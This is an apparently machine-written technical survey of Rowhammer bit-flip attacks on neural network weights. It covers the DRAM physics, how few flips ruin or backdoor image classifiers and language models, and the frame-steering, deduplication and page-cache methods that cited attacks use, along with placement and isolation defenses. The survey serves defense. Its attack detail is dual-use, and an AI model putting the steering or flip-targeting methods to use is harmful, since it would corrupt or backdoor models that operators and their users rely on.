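# Memory placement and isolation defenses for neural network weights against Rowhammer

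## How Rowhammer changes a model's weights

Rowhammer is a fault in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of almost every computer. When a program repeatedly opens one row of this memory, bits in nearby rows can change value, even if the program has no permission to read or write those rows. A neural network's weights are stored in DRAM as millions or billions of numbers, and changing very few of them can ruin the network's accuracy or plant a hidden behavior. Memory placement and isolation defenses are designed on the assumption that some bits will flip. They control which data is stored where flips happen and whose rows are next to it.

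### Cells, rows and refresh

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, and a transistor acts as the cell's switch. The cells form a grid called a bank. A wire called the wordline runs along each row and turns on all of that row's transistors together. To read anything, the memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to DRAM) has to activate a whole row, which copies the row's contents into a buffer. It has to close that row before it can open another in the same bank. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024) describes a typical layout for DDR5, the current generation of memory, with up to 32 banks on a sub-channel, 128K rows in each bank and 8 KB in each row. Each bank is divided into subarrays, which are electrically separate groups of 512 to about 2,000 rows.

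DRAM capacitors leak charge, so the controller refreshes every row, normally once every 64 milliseconds, by reading the row and writing the same values back at full charge. Rowhammer drains a cell faster than refresh can restore it. Once the cell has lost enough charge to read as the opposite value, the next refresh writes the wrong value back at full strength.

In *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain how the charge leaks away. Opening the aggressor row (the row that the attacker opens repeatedly) raises its wordline to a high voltage. Nearby defects in the silicon capture electrons while the voltage is high and release them when it drops, and some of that charge moves onto or off a neighboring capacitor. The voltage swing also couples into neighboring wordlines, as a signal in one cable leaks into the next, and briefly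 disturbs the switches of the victim row. A single opening has almost no effect, but Bai and colleagues' tests opened and closed a row every 50 nanoseconds, which allows about 1.28 million openings in 64 milliseconds.

The Rowhammer threshold is the number of activations within one refresh interval that first flips a bit. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements as low as about 10,000 on DDR4 modules, less than a hundredth of the activations that fit in that interval. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) puts the threshold at 140,000 a decade ago and around 500 for the latest DDR5 chips, but the DDR5 figure is speculation and shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Still, denser chips clearly flip after fewer activations.

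Distance matters as much as count when separating data. Both local effects fade quickly with distance, so they disturb the rows next to the aggressor most. However, Zhang and colleagues report a blast radius of up to six rows, which is the greatest distance at which an aggressor row can flip bits. A subarray boundary is a much better barrier than distance, though Bai and colleagues measured a weaker disturbance, ColumnDisturb, that travels along the shared column wiring into neighboring subarrays. Detecting it took 80 million activations at 85 °C over four seconds, about sixty times the normal refresh interval.

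Manufacturers build a defense called Target Row Refresh into most DDR4 modules. This circuit detects rows that are opened too often and refreshes their neighbors early. Irregular hammering patterns get around it, and the 2026 attacks on neural networks described below all worked on DDR4 modules.

### From weights to rows

An operating system allocates memory in frames rather than rows. Each frame is a 4 KiB block of physical memory that holds one page of a program's data. The memory controller splits the frame into 64 pieces of 64 bytes and spreads them over many banks so that it can fetch several at once. Saxena and colleagues build on the fact that all of a page's pieces lie in rows with the same number, whichever banks hold them. They call the set of all rows with one number, across all the banks, a global row. Because an ordinary page lies within one global row, software that knows the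 controller's mapping can keep two pages apart by keeping their global rows apart.

With 32 banks and 8 KiB per row, a global row holds 256 KiB, or 64 pages. (Machines with more channels have larger global rows.) If the controller spreads pages evenly, each single-bank row in it holds 128 bytes from each of the 64 pages. Under the common mappings, an aggressor row in one bank lies next to small pieces of dozens of pages, which may belong to many different programs. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that one row typically contains two pages, which is correct for the row's capacity but not for how many pages have data in it under these mappings.

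The DRAM chip applies a second layer of mapping, from row numbers to physical rows, which manufacturers keep confidential. Rows with consecutive numbers may not be physical neighbors, and Zhang and colleagues cite modules in which the two halves of one numbered row lie in different physical rows. Designers of any defense that guarantees distance between rows must first work out this mapping or leave a margin for it.

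Roy and colleagues give page counts for two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, each in two number formats. A page holds 1,024 weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers or 4,096 as 8-bit integers, so the integer version takes about a quarter of the space. The last column is the smallest number of 64-page global rows that could hold the model.

| Model | Format | Pages | Memory | Global rows, if packed |
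| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit floating point | 265 | 1.0 MiB | 5 |
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit integer | 66 | 0.3 MiB | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit floating point | 14,905 | 58.2 MiB | 233 |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit integer | 3,657 | 14.3 MiB | 58 |

A language model with 3.2 billion weights at one byte each would need about 781,000 pages. The operating system places these pages in whatever frames are free, so the weights end up scattered among other programs' data unless something prevents it.

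How a program loads the weights into memory also matters. It can map the model file directly, which places the weights in the page cache, the operating system's in-memory copy of file contents. All processes that read the file share this copy. Alternatively, the program can copy the weights into anonymous memory, which is private to the process.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Most bit flips in a model's weights do no noticeable harm. The harmful ones are concentrated in a few bit positions because of how computers represent numbers.

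A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Its value is

$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent} - 127} \times (1 + \text{mantissa})$$

A 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.75 is $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$, and its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the stored exponent, so the weight becomes $1.5 \times 2^{127}$, about $2.55 \times 10^{38}$, which dominates any sum that includes it. Flipping the second mantissa bit instead changes the weight to 0.875, and flips in lower mantissa bits change it even less. The mantissa takes up 23 of the 32 bits, so a random flip hits it 72% of the time.

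An 8-bit weight is stored as an integer, which the model multiplies by a fixed scale. The integer's top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64 down to 1. With a scale of 0.01, a stored 5 means 0.05. Flipping the top bit changes the stored value to −123 and the weight to −1.23, while flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.04. The top bit moves the weight 128 times as far as the lowest and about four times as far as the average over all eight bits. Because the integer has no exponent to corrupt, a single flip can change the weight by at most 128 times the scale, which is why 8-bit models tolerate random flips. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 by less than 1%, but 2 to 24 well-chosen flips lowered the accuracy of the models it attacked to the level of random guessing.

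Quantized models, which store most weights in a low-precision format such as 8-bit, keep a few small groups of parameters at high precision, such as the bias terms that a layer adds to its outputs. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that flips in these groups do far more damage than flips in the 8-bit weights. In six image and audio classifiers, a random flip in a typical 32-bit bias group changed the model's raw outputs, by expected squared change, 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in a typical 8-bit group. For ResNet18, the median accuracy loss from a single flip was 75 points in the high-precision parameters and zero in the 8-bit ones. The high-precision parameters occupy very few memory pages, so random flips rarely hit them, which explains why older results made the 8-bit format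 seem like a partial defense. An attacker who can target a page can hit these parameters without being able to target a specific bit. However, a defender also needs few resources to guard so few pages.

### How few flips are enough

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) established the problem in *Terminal Brain Damage*. They flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and tested the accuracy after each flip. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% relative to the original. In most of the models, 40–50% of the parameters were vulnerable, and every model had at least one parameter where a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%. The harmful flips were almost entirely in the exponent, and in the five models where the researchers counted flips by direction, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. This fits the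 arithmetic above, because a weight smaller than 2 in magnitude always has a 0 in its top exponent bit.

The Rowhammer part of that work is weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues simulated the attack using a database of flips recorded on 12 DRAM setups, because they thought results from their own modules would not generalize. The simulated attacker hammered a VGG-16 up to 300 times without controlling where the flips landed. This seriously damaged the model in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per setup, but results varied widely, with 24 damaging runs on the most vulnerable memory and 1 on another. The simulation also confined flips to the victim's process, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

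A backdoor is harder to notice than a ruined model because the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Earlier bit-flip backdoors needed ten to a hundred flips, but OneFlip, the attack in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), needs one. It avoids the top exponent bit, since a weight of $10^{38}$ would expose the attack, and flips a lower exponent bit in the model's last layer to make one weight somewhat larger than its neighbors, say 1.5 where it was 0.75. This has little effect on normal inputs. The trigger is a faint image pattern, computed in advance, that raises the input to that weight from around 0.1 to 10, and the product of 15 is large enough to determine the model's answer. Over four image datasets, triggered inputs got the attacker's answer 99.6% of the time on average,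 and accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extended the one-flip backdoor to quantized models.

An attack that plans one bit flip often causes several, however, because hammering a row disturbs every weak cell in it, including those that store weights the attacker meant to leave alone. Roy and colleagues reran OneFlip on three DDR4 modules and counted all the flips that came with the intended one. On the module with the fewest weak cells, the attack worked well against ResNet-20. On the module with the most, the backdoor succeeded 66.7% of the time and ordinary accuracy dropped to 64.2%, which any operator would notice. Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and hammered each page for a long time, so their results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Still, the extra flips seem to limit how stealthy the attack can be.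 They don't make it less damaging, since a model can lose a quarter of its accuracy from flips the attacker never intended.

### The attacker, and the four steps of an attack

In the usual threat model, the attacker can only run an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same physical machine as the model. The program could be another customer's job on a cloud server or another application on a device. The operating system is uncompromised and up to date, and its access controls work. These controls don't stop Rowhammer because it flips bits without writing to them, so no permission check applies to the flip.

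Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the model vary more. Li and colleagues and Roy and colleagues assume the attacker has a copy of the weights, which is realistic for public models but much less so for private ones. Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the architecture. Li and colleagues rate the practical risk of their attack as low because many companies keep their models confidential and getting onto the right machine may be hard. The later work removes the confidentiality obstacle for attacks that only aim to wreck a model, but getting onto the right machine may still be hard.

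Under this threat model, an attack requires four steps. Zhang and colleagues count three because they do not list the search for weak cells separately. They observe that every software defense they surveyed tries to prevent one of the steps.

**Finding flippable cells.** Only some cells flip, and which ones do varies from chip to chip. The attacker finds them by hammering its own program's memory and recording what changes, which researchers call templating. Li and colleagues found that the same cells flipped again after a reboot, so the record stays useful. It is hard to stop a program from testing its own memory, but the machine's owner can make the attacker's record useless by running the same test first and keeping weights off every frame that fails.

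The attacker next needs a page of weights to be placed in one of the vulnerable frames. The operating system chooses the frame for each page, so the attacker has to influence that choice, which is called steering. Steering is possible because memory allocators are predictable. Linux, in particular, tends to reuse the most recently freed frames first. Steering is easier when the attacker and the victim share a physical frame, which happens if the attacker can open the same model file or if the system merges identical pages of different programs into one copy (memory deduplication). Two families of defenses target this step, one by ending shared copies of model files and the other by controlling how frames pass from one program to the next.

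To hammer the weights, an attacker needs access to rows within their blast radius. Guard rows prevent this by leaving the rows in that radius unused. Isolating allocators give each security domain (a set of memory whose users trust one another) its own stretch of DRAM, so a program can flip bits only in its own domain. Other defenses count how often rows are opened, and refresh or move the most sensitive weight rows before the count reaches the threshold for bit flips. Graphics card memory is also DRAM and needs the same separation, but with different tools.

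**Letting the corrupted model serve.** After the flip, the attacker has little left to do except send triggered inputs if the goal was a backdoor. A server typically loads a model once and uses that copy for as long as it runs. Roy and colleagues point out that the file on disk stays clean. Reloading the model therefore removes both the damage and the evidence, so an auditor who loads a fresh copy will find nothing wrong. Placement and isolation don't help at this stage. Checking the weights in memory against a known-good record can reveal the change, but Li and colleagues note that such checks usually run at intervals, which leaves time for a flip in between, and that running them more often takes more processor time and memory bandwidth.

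## Ending shared copies of model files

An attacker can steer the weights into vulnerable memory much more easily when the attacker's program and the victim's share a physical copy of them, through a common model file or memory deduplication. Giving each user a private copy removes that advantage but takes more memory.

### How a mapped file becomes shared memory

When a serving program maps a weight file, Linux reserves a range of the program's addresses for the file. Zhang and colleagues explain that the kernel (the core of the operating system) loads the contents only on demand. The first time the program accesses a page of the file, the kernel picks a free frame, reads 4 KiB from disk into it, and records the frame in the program's page table, which translates the program's addresses into physical ones. The frame is then part of the page cache. If another program maps the same file and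 accesses the same page, the kernel records the same frame in that program's page table. The second program needs only permission to read the file.

Weight files stay shared even when programs map them as "private" in Linux. The kernel gives a program its own copy of a page only when the program writes to it, and a serving program has no reason to write to its weights.

An attacker can work out from the file's layout which byte of which page holds each weight. In an 8-bit model whose weights begin at the start of the file, weight 1,000,000 is byte 576 of page 244 (counting from zero), whichever frame the kernel picks for that page. The attacker can also influence which frame that is, because the kernel picks it when a program first touches the page, and that program can be the attacker's. If the page is already cached, the attacker must first get it evicted, which is possible because the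 kernel reclaims cached pages when memory runs short.

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, found 381,962 flippable cells in 128 MB of memory, or about 12 per 32,768-bit page. A random frame therefore has roughly a 1 in 2,800 chance of having a flippable cell at one chosen bit position, but an attacker can expect about 12 matches among all 32,768 frames in that memory. A backdoor that needs ten matches in ten different pages is fairly easy for an attacker who can pick the frames, though it would be practically impossible if the pages were placed at random.

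The same arithmetic limits how many flips an attacker can place in one page. Tol and colleagues estimated a 3% chance of matching two chosen positions in the same page, assuming 34 flippable cells per page. At the measured average of 12, the chance is closer to 0.4%, so attackers who target weights usually plan one flip per page.

A flip in the page cache also survives a restart of the serving program, because the new process maps the same frame. When a program modifies a cached page in the normal way, the kernel marks the page as changed and later writes it to disk. A hardware flip sets no such mark, and the kernel keeps giving the corrupted page to every program that reads the file. To remove the damage, the operator has to evict the file from the cache or reboot, so that the system reads the file from disk again.

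### Two attacks through the weight file

The early attacks on real machines relied on this kind of sharing. Yao and colleagues designed DeepHammer to ruin the model, and assumed the attacker could map the victim's weight file read-only. Tol and colleagues instead wanted a backdoor that left ordinary accuracy mostly intact. Both groups attacked 8-bit models. As a baseline for the table, random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

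| Attack | Model and dataset | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHammer | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 2 | 72.0% | 0.2% | – |
| DeepHammer | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 89.4% | 10.3% | – |
| DeepHammer | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 21 | 90.7% | 10.9% | – |
| DeepHammer | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24 | 69.5% | 0.2% | – |
| Don't Knock | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.8% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
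| Don't Knock | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99 | 93.1% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| Don't Knock | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,475 | 76.1% | 68.9% | 96.2% |

The DeepHammer results come from a DDR3 machine with very weak memory, in which the researchers found about 600,000 flippable cells. To imitate better memory, they reran the attack using only a random sample of those cells. When the sample was one cell in a thousand, the attack still ruined AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed against VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 is a small model, so the attacker had few pages to choose from. DeepHammer also had to allocate about 12% of the system's memory while it arranged the pages. An operator could in principle notice this, although DeepHammer released most of that memory before hammering.

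Tol and colleagues worked on DDR4 with Target Row Refresh enabled, which makes their result more relevant to current machines. Their accuracy figures include only flips that matched flippable cells in their memory. It is less clear whether they carried out all 1,475 flips against ResNet-50 in one run, which would take about ten minutes at their rate of 400 milliseconds per row.

Cutting off access to the model file would have stopped both of these attacks as described, but attackers can now do more. CoarseHammer, the 2026 attack by Abumandour and colleagues, reaches weights in private memory without opening the file.

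### Memory deduplication

Memory deduplication can make programs share a frame even if they have no file in common. The Linux version, Kernel Same-page Merging (KSM), is mainly used on servers that run many virtual machines with similar software. A kernel thread compares pages in the memory registered for merging. When it finds a match, it keeps one physical copy, marks it read-only, points every owner's page table at that copy and frees the rest.

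*Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) showed how an attacker could use kernel same-page merging (KSM) to choose where a victim's data was stored in physical memory. The attacker and victim were separate virtual machines on one server. The attacker guessed the exact contents of a page in the victim's memory and created an identical page on a frame with a suitable flippable cell. If KSM kept the attacker's frame when it merged the two pages, the victim's data was then stored in that frame. Scanning was slow, but fast enough for the attack to be practical. With Ubuntu's default settings at the time, KSM scanned about 20 MB per second, so a full pass over two 2 GB virtual machines took about 200 seconds.

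The read-only mark normally makes merging safe. If a virtual machine tries to write to a merged page, the processor stops the write and the kernel gives that machine its own copy to modify, a mechanism called copy-on-write. Rowhammer can flip a bit in the merged page without writing to it, so the kernel makes no copy and both virtual machines read the changed bit from then on.

Razavi and colleagues attacked cryptographic keys, not weights. In 300 automated attempts to corrupt the public key that controls login to the victim, 252 worked the first time, with a median of 5.3 minutes per successful attack. Barua, Pan and Al Faruque (2022), in *BayesImposter*, later used the same combination of merging and hammering against industrial control software. They had to predict the contents of a page that held changing control commands, which is much harder than copying a known file. (They also list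 Windows Server's Data Deduplication as an equivalent of KSM. That feature removes duplicate data from disks and does not merge memory.)

None of the attacks on model weights described so far used deduplication. The attacks by Yao and colleagues and by Tol and colleagues relied on the weight file, while Abumandour and colleagues directly steered the placement of private pages. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists *Flip Feng Shui* separately from the attacks on neural networks.

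An attacker could probably use deduplication against a public model. The attack requires the exact contents of a 4 KiB page, which anyone who downloads the weights has. Zeng, a OneFlip researcher, told SecurityWeek that companies often release or sell the models they train, which makes the weights easy to know. If the victim's virtual machine maps the file, its page boundaries also match those of the downloaded copy, but if it copies the weights into the heap, the attacker would also have to reproduce how the loader aligns them within pages.

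KSM's design kept Razavi and colleagues from moving a merged page to another frame for a second flip after the first. This would have been a minor obstacle for attacks on weights, which are already designed around one flip per page. Private weights are safer from this attack, since an attacker who can't predict a page's contents can't produce a match. The exception is a private model fine-tuned from a public one, if the fine-tuning left whole pages of weights unchanged.

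### Turning deduplication off

Razavi and colleagues recommend disabling deduplication wherever security matters. They also measured how much more memory this would require, using 1,011 memory snapshots of virtual machines built from public Azure images. The machines needed 506 GB without deduplication and 108 GB with it, a saving of 79%. Deduplicating only pages filled with zeros brought the total to 271 GB, a saving of 46%.

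Zero-page merging has been judged too wasteful for general cloud use, but the case for it is stronger on a server that mainly holds models. It merges a page of weights only if every value in the page is zero. The merged zero page would need protection, because a bit flip in it would affect every program that shares it.

A different proposal, from Razavi and colleagues, keeps full merging but moves each merged page to a random new frame, so that the attacker can't choose where it ends up. They note that an attacker who uses up nearly all free memory can leave the kernel with only a few frames to pick from, including those the attacker has just released. The server would therefore have to keep a large reserve of free frames, and they left its size to future work.

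The defaults have improved since 2016, at least on some systems. As of 2025, the standard Linux kernel starts with the KSM scanner off, and the scanner considers only private memory that a program has registered. On an ordinary machine, this excludes the page cache. But a virtual machine's entire memory, including its own page cache, counts as private memory on the host. QEMU, the program that usually runs virtual machines on Linux, registers that memory by default, so enabling the scanner is enough to start merging memory between tenants. Some virtualization distributions turn the scanner on automatically when memory runs short.

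An administrator who turns KSM off on a running server should also separate the pages it has already merged. Setting KSM to 0 stops the scanner but leaves those pages merged, while setting it to 2 stops the scanner and separates them.

Restricting merging to one tenant still saves some memory. VMware's ESXi hypervisor has worked roughly this way since about 2015. By default it merges pages only within a single virtual machine, and an administrator can allow merging within a chosen group. On Linux, the operator can exclude a sensitive virtual machine by starting QEMU with merging disabled for it. Either approach works only if it separates parties that don't trust each other, so two customers inside one virtual machine are still exposed to each other.

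### Permissions, separate files and private memory

For a shared file, the easiest fix is to remove other users' permission to read it. An attacker who can't open the file can't map its frames or be the first to load one of its pages. Mapping a downloaded copy of the same public model doesn't give the attacker access to those frames, because Linux caches each file separately even if the contents are identical.

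Changing a file's permissions does not remove existing mappings, so the operator has to set the permissions before untrusted programs start. Containers (isolated programs that share one kernel) need particular care because those started from the same image usually read its files from one underlying copy. A model included in a common image can therefore be shared between customers who have no access to each other's directories.

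Some deployments can't restrict access to the model file because several tenants legitimately use it. Each tenant can instead have its own copy. A hard link isn't enough, because it is only a second name for the same file and leads to the same cached frames. Separate copies also help only if deduplication is off between tenants. Otherwise, KSM can merge identical pages from two virtual machines that hold separate copies of the model.

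Reading the weights into anonymous memory goes further, because no other program can map those frames through the file. The loader determines whether this happens. As of 2025, safetensors, a common format for distributing weights, maps its files. So does llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, unless the user passes `--no-mmap`. PyTorch's `torch.load` reads weights into private memory unless the caller asks for mapping. This matches Abumandour and colleagues' experiments, in which the victim loaded its model with PyTorch and the weights ended up in the heap.

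Inspecting the running process is more reliable than checking the file format to see whether a model uses a shared copy of its weights. A program that maps a file but then converts the weights to another number format creates a private copy, and defaults change between releases. Linux lists every file a process has mapped, and how much of it is in memory, in `/proc/<pid>/smaps`. If the weight file appears there with gigabytes resident, the model is probably using the page cache.

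Private memory does not protect weights from bit flips that occur before loading. An ordinary read copies data from the kernel's page cache into the program's own memory, so if an attacker has already flipped a bit in the cached page, the private copy will contain the same error. The operator can guard against this by restricting access to the file, by using direct input and output (which bypasses the cache), or by comparing the private copy with a known checksum after loading.

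Private copies also make it harder to check for damage later. With a mapped file, an ordinary checksum of the file reads the same cached frames as the model, so it will reveal a bit flip while those frames stay cached. Once the weights are in private memory, the checksum covers only the file and will still match even if the running model is corrupt. The serving program has to check its own memory instead.

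The kernel still chooses which physical frames hold weights in private memory. An attacker who can no longer map the weights may still be able to influence that choice, as in CoarseHammer.

### What private copies cost

Suppose eight processes on one server each run a model with 14 GB of weights. If they all map one file, the weights take up 14 GB of memory. If each process has a private copy, they take up 8 × 14 = 112 GB, so ending the sharing takes another 98 GB. On a server with 128 GB of memory, private copies leave 16 GB for everything else, including the working memory that each process needs with or without sharing.

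That is the worst case, and it makes sense only if the eight processes belong to eight tenants who don't trust one another, because the number of tenants matters rather than the number of processes. In the table, "two tenants" means that each tenant runs four of the eight processes.

| Arrangement | Copies | Memory for weights | Who can map the weights | Processes harmed by one flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
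| All map one readable file | 1 | 14 GB | Any program that may read the file | 8 |
| One restricted file for each of two tenants | 2 | 28 GB | Programs of that tenant | 4 |
| Private copy in each process | 8 | 112 GB | That process only | 1 |
| One owning process answers all requests | 1 | 14 GB | The owning process only | 8 |

Having one process own the weights is usually the best compromise. It loads them into private memory, and the other processes send it inputs and receive outputs. Only the owner maps the weights, so memory use returns to roughly 14 GB. If all eight processes belong to the same operator, an even simpler option is for the owner to load the model and then create the others as child processes. The children share its private frames through copy-on-write, and unrelated programs still can't map them.

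A single bit flip in the owning process's copy harms every tenant it serves, whereas a flip in a private copy harms only one process. The owning process also handles every tenant's inputs, so they all have to trust it, and a crash interrupts them all. Still, most hosted models already work this way, with customers sending requests to a service that the provider runs. For these services, the design needs almost no extra memory, and the main job is to keep other programs on the machine from reading the weight file.

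The calculation applies to models that run on the main processor. If the model runs on a graphics card, the lasting copy is in the card's own memory, and the program may need the copy in main memory only while loading.

### Shared library code

Keeping a private copy of the weights doesn't protect the code that uses them. Most machine learning programs rely on a shared library for matrix multiplication, and the library's code is in the page cache like any other file. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues attacked this code instead of the model. Their attack, FrameFlip, changes one bit in the widely used library OpenBLAS.

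The researchers targeted conditional jumps, the instructions a program uses to choose between two paths. On common Intel and AMD processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Flipping that bit sends the calculation down the wrong path but leaves a valid instruction, so the program may carry on without crashing. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, and fine-tuning the model doesn't undo the flip.

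In the ImageNet tests, VGG-16, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 all fell from 72–76% accuracy to 0%. This is worse than random guessing because the wrong path is always the same, which makes the answers consistently wrong. Many of the jumps also damaged more than one model. The researchers tested 116 of the damaging jumps on ten combinations of model and dataset and found several that did severe damage in all ten.

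Defenses that monitor the model performed poorly against FrameFlip. DeepDyve compares the main model's answers with those of a smaller checking model, and its false-alarm rate reached 99.42% because both models called the same corrupted library. A checksum of the weights would not detect the attack, because FrameFlip leaves the weights unchanged.

Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated FrameFlip for models running on the main processor under Linux and did not test the equivalent libraries for graphics cards. They also assumed that the program loads the library dynamically, as a separate file. If the developer instead builds the library into the program, which is called static linking, the attacker can no longer find the target through the common library file. However, the program file also has pages in the cache, and the same problem returns if the attacker can read it. Static linking should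 therefore be combined with restricted read permissions. This is fairly easy on Linux, where users can run a program file without permission to read it.

Private copies of code also take far less memory than private copies of weights. The OpenBLAS build that Li, Wang and colleagues examined had 843,724 instructions, which probably take up less than 10 MB. Eight copies would take up less than 80 MB, compared with the 98 GB of extra memory for the weights in the example above. Mutually distrusting tenants therefore have little reason to share this library, even on a server that is short of memory. The researchers also suggest that the operating system limit how much of the page cache one process can fill, which would make it harder to evict library pages and reload them elsewhere.

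*Unveiling Single-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* (2023) describes how compilers such as TVM and Glow can turn a model into code, in the form of a shared library that other programs load. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* reports that an average of 1.4 bit flips on DDR4 reduced such models to random guessing across 16 compiled programs. Keeping the weight file secret is therefore not enough if the compiled library is readable. Both files need the same permissions, and both need separate copies where tenants don't trust each other.

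## Stopping an attacker from choosing where private weights land

An attacker can still steer weights in private memory because Linux hands out frames in a predictable order.

### How Linux hands out frames

Linux manages free memory with the buddy allocator, which groups free frames into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 4 MB, and keeps a separate list for each size. When a list runs out, the allocator splits a block of the next size up, hands out one half and puts the other on the smaller list (Migliorelli, Mambretti and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Cache Attacks for the Linux Kernel via PCP Massaging*). Saxena and colleagues cite a finding that server memory breaks up into small pieces within an hour of normal work.

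All processor cores share these lists, so a core has to lock them before it takes a frame. To avoid the delay of locking, each core also has its own short list of free frames. Some papers call this list the page frame cache, but it is unrelated to the page cache. The kernel takes single frames from the top of the core's list and refills the list in batches when it is empty. Freed frames go back on top, so the kernel reuses the most recently freed frame first.

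*ExplFrame* (2019), the first security analysis of the per-core list, points out that the list holds frames freed by every process on the core. If one program frees a frame and another program on that core then needs a page, the second program gets that frame. The kernel erases the contents first, so this is normally harmless. But an attacker who knows that a frame has flippable cells can free it just before the victim loads its weights, and the victim will probably receive it.

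Keeping other users' programs off the server's cores blocks the simplest way for an attacker to choose where private weights land. It isn't enough alone, because *Rubicon* (Bölcskei, Jattke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a steering technique that also works across cores, according to *SLasH-DSA* (2025).

### Steering during fine-tuning

*DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) uses the per-core list to attack private weights. The victim downloads a clean public model and fine-tunes it with PyTorch on the CPU. The attacker knows the public model, has about 5% of the victim's data, and flips bits during fine-tuning. PyTorch keeps each layer's weights in the same memory throughout training, so the attacker has to steer the pages only once, even if it flips bits in several rounds.

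Across five combinations of model and dataset, 11 to 49 flips produced backdoors that worked 97.8% of the time on average, while ordinary accuracy fell by about 0.1%. Some of that success came from the trigger pattern itself, which fooled the fine-tuned ResNet-50 58.6% of the time without any flips. The backdoor becomes part of the trained model, so the file that the victim saves contains it. Reloading the weights undoes an attack on a running model, but it doesn't remove this backdoor.

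DeepVenom has to flip particular bits, so each chosen page must land on a frame with a flippable cell in the right position. *BridgeHammer* (2026) has the same requirement, and its preparation produces a fixed list that pairs model pages with vulnerable frames. A defense that disturbs this pairing even slightly would hurt both attacks. CoarseHammer doesn't need the pairing, so it is harder to disrupt.

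### CoarseHammer

CoarseHammer targets the small groups of parameters that quantized models keep at high precision. In image and audio classifiers, these are mainly biases stored as 32-bit integers. The model adds each bias to every output of one channel in a layer, so flipping one of the bias's upper bits pushes the whole channel to its highest or lowest value on every input. In language models, the targets are the normalization weights, which rescale values between layers, and the biases in the attention layers. Flipping any bit of these parameters helps the attacker, who therefore needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights.

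Abumandour and colleagues tested six classifiers and four language models. They first assumed perfect placement and flipped random bits within the target parameters. A run counted as a success if accuracy fell to no better than always giving the most common answer. At least 89.8% of runs on each classifier succeeded within 32 flips, and at least 81.5% of runs on each language model succeeded within 64. When they instead spread 64 flips over all the parameters, five of the six classifiers were almost unaffected, and at most 12.5% of runs on any language model succeeded.

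Abumandour and colleagues then carried out the attack on an Intel desktop running Linux 7.0, with DDR4 memory that uses Target Row Refresh. The attacker tested 1 GiB of memory, chose 16 frames whose flippable cells lined up well with the target parameters, and steered the victim's pages onto them. The attacker learned when the target pages would receive their frames by loading a dummy model with the same architecture, which works because the loading order depends only on the shapes and types of the parameter arrays. The table gives averages per load, except for the final accuracy, which is a median. The paper reports these results for nine of the ten models, leaving out DenseNet121.

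| Model | Pages with target bits | Of these, on the 16 frames | Flips in target bits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet8 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 18.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 50.4 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 22.4 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
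| DS-CNN | 10.5 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 142 | 15.8 | 66.9 | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 289 | 15.1 | 64.2 | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 227 | 15.6 | 66.3 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 259 | 15.7 | 67.0 | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

All four language models fell to chance accuracy. They were easy to attack because their normalization weights fill whole pages, so almost any flip in a steered page hits a normalization weight. The small classifiers were harder to attack. With 4 prepared frames instead of 16, ResNet8 and DS-CNN received a useful flip in fewer than half of the loads.

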